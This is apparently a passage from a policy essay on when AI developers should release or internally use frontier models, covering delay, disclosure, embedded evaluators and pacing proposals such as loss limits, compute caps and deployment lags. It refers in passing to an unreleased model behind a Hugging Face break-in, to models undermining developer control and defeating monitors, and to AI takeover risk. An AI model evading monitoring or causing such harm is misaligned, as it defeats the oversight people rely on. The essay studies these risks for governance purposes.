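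This reasoning works best when mistakes are small enough to learn from. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky to release in the ordinary way. It might limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed but not the AI itself. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's position favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hard to get before launch, when outside evaluators often have only a week or two.

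Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on what happens outside the AI companies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI might find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found faster ways to test the drugs. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on restricting access to them.

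Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their view of institutions supports both sides of the argument about release. If organisations adapt slowly, defenders need more time before release, because attackers can try a new tool without waiting for the next budget, as a hospital might have to. But defenders may also learn little from a warning about a model they have never used.

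### Cyberattack, biology, loss of control and power

Delay affects each risk differently.

| Risk | How delay could help | How delay could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Chosen defenders fix flaws first | Other defenders lack the model too |
| Biological misuse | Fewer people can get dangerous help | Honest researchers wait for help that filters could have made safe |
| Loss of control | Developers can study the model longer | The model keeps shaping its successors out of public sight |
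| Concentration of power | Rivals and hostile states cannot copy the model's answers | A few people have sole use of the strongest model |

The disagreement about cyberattacks is mostly a factual one about whether defenders can fix flaws in time. Companies with their own security staff often can, but no plausible delay is long enough for volunteer maintainers. At the rate they patched flaws between May and November, volunteers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog of reports from Anthropic's scans, though some of those reports are false alarms.

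Biological defences take longer to build than software patches. Vaccine research and disease monitoring can take years, so a delay of a few months matters less than an early forecast. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking, but that refusals are also a better remedy there because they hinder fewer defenders. If that is right, a developer can release a hosted model and block dangerous biology requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Refusals give little protection once the weights are public, so the case for delay is much stronger for publishing weights than for opening a hosted service.

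Toner excludes loss of control from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face supports her caution. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so delaying a public launch would not have prevented it.

Patel argues that a company which does not trust a model with the public should not trust it to build its successor either. He thinks the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before using a model for AI research. Misuse is an exception, because the public includes people who will work hard to misuse a model, and a company can reasonably trust its own researchers with things it would not give to criminals. His argument is stronger when the worry is the model's own behaviour,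 because a model that its developer cannot monitor is at least as dangerous inside the company as outside it.

Patel also expects public use to reveal problems before a model starts doing research. AdamYedidia found most of the essay convincing but doubts that a trouble-free public period is much evidence that a model is safe for research. Experience with Mythos Preview partly supports this doubt, since pilot use outside Anthropic did not reveal the problems that the company's own staff found. A full public release would reveal more than a pilot, but customers do not give a model access to the systems that train its successor.

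The strongest argument against delay is that it could concentrate power. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Altman's view that the world should accept some harm in return for the benefits of AI and public access to it, though not a serious loss of control. He called the idea of one lab holding the technology and sharing out the gains "a completely unacceptable trade-off". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI earns money by selling access, but the argument does not depend on the company's motives.

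A hosted release spreads power only partly, because customers can lose access to the model overnight, as Fable 5's users did. Publishing the weights spreads power further, but nobody can undo it. Faster research by rivals weakens the leading company's control over the technology, but it also makes the race between companies harder to slow.

Informing the public also does not always require a release. Google and Mozilla acted on the December warning about cryptography even though the methods stayed secret. But outsiders who have only a warning must trust the company and the government that issued it, and they cannot look for dangers that neither has noticed.

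### Which risk should decide?

Better evidence could settle how fast defenders make repairs. It would not settle how to compare a fairly likely attack with an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay has a 10% chance of preventing an attack that would kill 1,000 people. On average it saves 100 lives. If the delay also raises the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, it costs more lives than it saves once that increase exceeds

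100 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 million

Nobody can estimate such a small change in probability. People who accept the calculation will nearly always decide based on whether they think delay raises or lowers the risk of takeover, while those who distrust such figures will give more weight to cyberattacks, which have already harmed people.

Whether a delay makes people safer depends on what the company does in the meantime. Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview for research and for training other models while it was withheld from the public, so the delay did not slow that work. A delay that also stopped such internal use would answer the main objection in *Beware delaying public deployment*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the broader possibility of the whole field slowing down as systems get closer to improving themselves.

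## What could keep time open for a decision?

People have more time to decide when they learn earlier what a model can do, or when its use starts later. A developer can do some of both on its own by testing checkpoints during training and making staff wait for the results before using the model. Governments and the public depend on someone telling them what the model can do. Slowing development could gain far more time, but a company that slows down alone can gain no more than its lead over its rivals.

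### A check before internal use

Anthropic could turn its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview into a stricter check. It would rehearse the tests on earlier checkpoints, repeat them on the first usable version, and not use that version for real work until someone with the power to block that use had seen the results.

Many companies already have written policies that could keep some time open for a decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 published policies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. But these conditions may apply only late or at very high levels of danger. For example, OpenAI's policy requires security controls during development once a model reaches its High level, but requires full safeguards during development only at its Critical level.

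Testing only the final version also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A check should therefore examine the monitoring too, and take place before any test that runs the model with its safeguards off.

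During the wait, the company loses whatever work the model would have done. A developer could also object that it learned most about Mythos Preview by using it, so a longer wait would only delay what it learns. But staff can use a model on easily reversed work while the check continues. Rehearsing the check also shortens the wait, because testers can repair faulty software, find experts and agree on what counts as a bad result before the model is finished.

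Anthropic's own research leaders decided whether staff could use Mythos Preview. A board committee with no launch date to meet would be a more credible judge, though it would still depend on staff for information.

### Disclosure about models at work inside the company

Disclosure does not postpone anything, but it lets governments and the public learn sooner. Charnock and colleagues list what a developer should disclose about models that do sensitive internal work:

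| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills, large advances over public models, share of internal computing that these models use |
| Usage | Types of task, how long a model works without human direction, share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Monitoring methods, and attempts to defeat them |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, planned responses to worrying behaviour |

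The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. For companies that find the full list too much, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four items: advances over public models, safeguards, human review of changes to training, and the behaviours staff watch for and how staff would respond.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to a chapter in a system card, because a card covers one released model and can leave out other internal work. They also draw on Kwon and Casper's (2026) study of gaps in regulation, which points out that internal systems change continuously through further training and new connections to other software. This means no single date is the natural one for a report, so Charnock and colleagues would supplement their 90-day schedule with a report after any significant change. One possible trigger is a change that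 undermines the company's safety case, its written argument that using the system is safe.

They did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of the work to go into the first inventory of models. Rivals could also learn about a new training run from disclosures and speed up in response. Companies might avoid looking for faults they would have to reveal. Summaries and confidential reports reduce these problems but do not remove them.

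Outsiders cannot easily check a company's report, which is a more basic difficulty. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement stays on record. But a company can leave out uncertainty without writing anything false. For example, Anthropic expressed less doubt about its speed-up in its public August risk report than in the private version.

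### Outsiders inside the company

Embedded assessors can check such claims against internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

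Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish without an Anthropic veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information. For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR took no payment for that work except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny.

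OpenAI chose four organisations and named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines their announcements with details from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
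| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. If Transluce found a danger in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, the public would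 not learn of the danger from Transluce's report.

Under a different restriction, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work in public.

These rights partly address the complaint that the company still controls the evidence. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But none of these terms lets an assessor stop a model.

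Publication may also come too late. METR worked inside Anthropic for 78 days before it finished its assessment, while Mythos Preview went from first internal use to limited release in 42 days. To affect decisions about the model they are assessing, assessors need permission to warn a government without waiting for the final report.

### Better evidence for the US government

Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this review because the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

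It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The federation concedes that another assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the department. That addresses the expense better than the time, since the centres would still need to prepare their tests before the 30 days began.

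It also proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. This could give defenders more time even if the review stayed the same length. A hospital or power company that knew the criteria could qualify before a model existed and start work on the first day of its limited release.

### Forecasts during training

A developer can prepare tests and defences sooner if it can predict a model's abilities before training ends. One useful measure is pretraining loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

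loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A lower loss means better prediction. The measure leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later.

A forecast based on a model's loss can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A developer therefore needs to repeat its forecast during reinforcement learning, using tests of the specific skills it is worried about.

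Past trends can also mislead. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Anyone who extended the old trend would have expected one year of the new progress to take about seven years. A 2025 study in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* predicted models' ratings from their release dates, then used those ratings to predict their scores as agents. A sudden change of pace would make those predictions less accurate too.

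A forecast is a better reason to prepare than to decide, because if the forecast proves wrong, the company has built tests early and defenders have repaired software that needed repair anyway. Measuring a model's loss takes little extra work because developers already do it, though publishing the figures helps rivals judge how far ahead a company is.

Publication also gives the public some warning. Anthropic's charts included unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So outsiders learned in early December that a stronger model existed, but not which dangerous skills it had.

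### Slowing development

Pacing means deliberately delaying the date when models reach a given capability. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes it from a pause because developers could speed up or slow down depending on how well society was coping. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Since then, researchers and companies have discussed at least three ways to do it.

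One option is a limit on loss. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

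Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because companies could improve an imperfect standard and even a temporary delay would give more time.

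Another way to keep time open is to cap the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to verify such a cap. A company logs every computing job, sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks the totals. In the paper's example, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would do research more slowly but could earn more from its existing models.

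In a post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast self-improvement by AI) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* separately estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing, which no company has tried, would slow progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

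A cap works only if auditors can find all the computing and recognise its purpose. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it allocates computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A limit on the size of a training run would be simpler, but 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

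The third way would postpone internal use directly. Under an *X*-month lag, a company could use only models at least *X* months old for AI research, or newer ones no more capable than those. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two. A lag also needs computing audits because a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

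Under all three, a company may hold better training methods, spare chips or a stronger model in reserve, then advance quickly when the limit ends. The delay is still useful if people use it to improve safeguards, but it could make the next jump in capability harder to handle.

### Agreement between companies and countries

If Anthropic alone had stopped at Mythos Preview, OpenAI would still have released a model with similar hacking ability 16 days after Anthropic's limited release. Pachocki's proposal addresses this by having each company commit to the same limits. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has crossed a limit, and they want a third party to do so.

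Governments could turn such commitments into law. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter in July 2026, to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The paper suggests that domestic rules might have to come first.

If the US slowed down, China might overtake it. Lifland and colleagues argue that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer advances to steal. This is plausible for a short delay. But Chinese developers also do their own research, so a US slowdown much longer than their lag would probably let them catch up.

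An international agreement would remove that limit if countries could enforce it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that AI's dependence on large amounts of computing from a very specific supply chain would help with enforcement. Countries that control the supply could provide chips only to those that accept inspections. The essay is pessimistic about restraint overall, even within one country, but says political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

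### The proposals on one timeline

In the invented example from the opening section, internal use starts on 3 March. The developer learns of a dangerous skill on 25 March, the government on 10 April, and the public at release on 1 May. The table applies each proposal to this example separately, with invented but modest effects. The government still learns 16 days after the developer unless the proposal changes that delay.

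| Change to the example | Days added before internal use | Days added before release |
|---|---|---|
| Check: real work waits until 7 days after the results | 29 for everyone | 0 |
| Rehearsed tests: results on 8 March | 17 for developer and government | 17 for developer and government |
| Disclosure: government told on 25 March, public on 10 April | 16 for government, 21 for public | 16 for government, 21 for public |
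| Embedded assessors who may warn the government on 25 March | 16 for government | 16 for government |
| Forecast on 15 February that is good enough to act on | 38 for developer and government | 38 for developer and government |
| Three-month lag: internal use from 1 June | 90 for everyone | 0 |
| Release postponed to 30 June, with a rival ready on 20 May | 0 | 19 for everyone, or 60 if the rival agrees to wait |

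Disclosure and embedded assessors each gain the government the same 16 days, so having both makes the gain more reliable but doesn't lengthen it. A report due only every 90 days would gain no time here if the previous one came out on 1 March, because the next would arrive 29 days after release. If an independent assessment of the kind the Federation of American Scientists wants took 10 of the government's original 21 days, officials would have 11 left to act, with better evidence.

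A cap on research computing delays the next model but adds no time to decide about one that is already finished. If the next model would have been ready on 1 July, a cap that halved the speed of research from 1 March would delay it by 122 days, to 31 October.

The less demanding proposals work better together. Suppose the company rehearses its tests, gets results on 8 March and tells the government that day. Internal work starts on 15 March, and the public gets a summary on 24 March. Staff wait 12 days for the model, compared with 29 if the company adopts the check alone.

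| Decision-maker | Internal use: before | Internal use: after | Release: before | Release: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 22 days too late | 7 days | 37 days | 54 days |
| Government | 38 days too late | 7 days | 21 days | 54 days |
| Public | 59 days too late | 9 days too late | 0 days | 38 days |

A government that needs 45 days to verify the danger and act could now do so before release, but not before internal use. To act before internal use, it would need the company to wait longer before using the model or to share a reliable forecast during training.

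If someone steals the weights on 20 April and uses them that day, earlier testing still gives the developer 43 days from the test results, compared with 26 in the original example. Postponing the release from 1 May to 30 June would add no time, because the thief would already be using the model.
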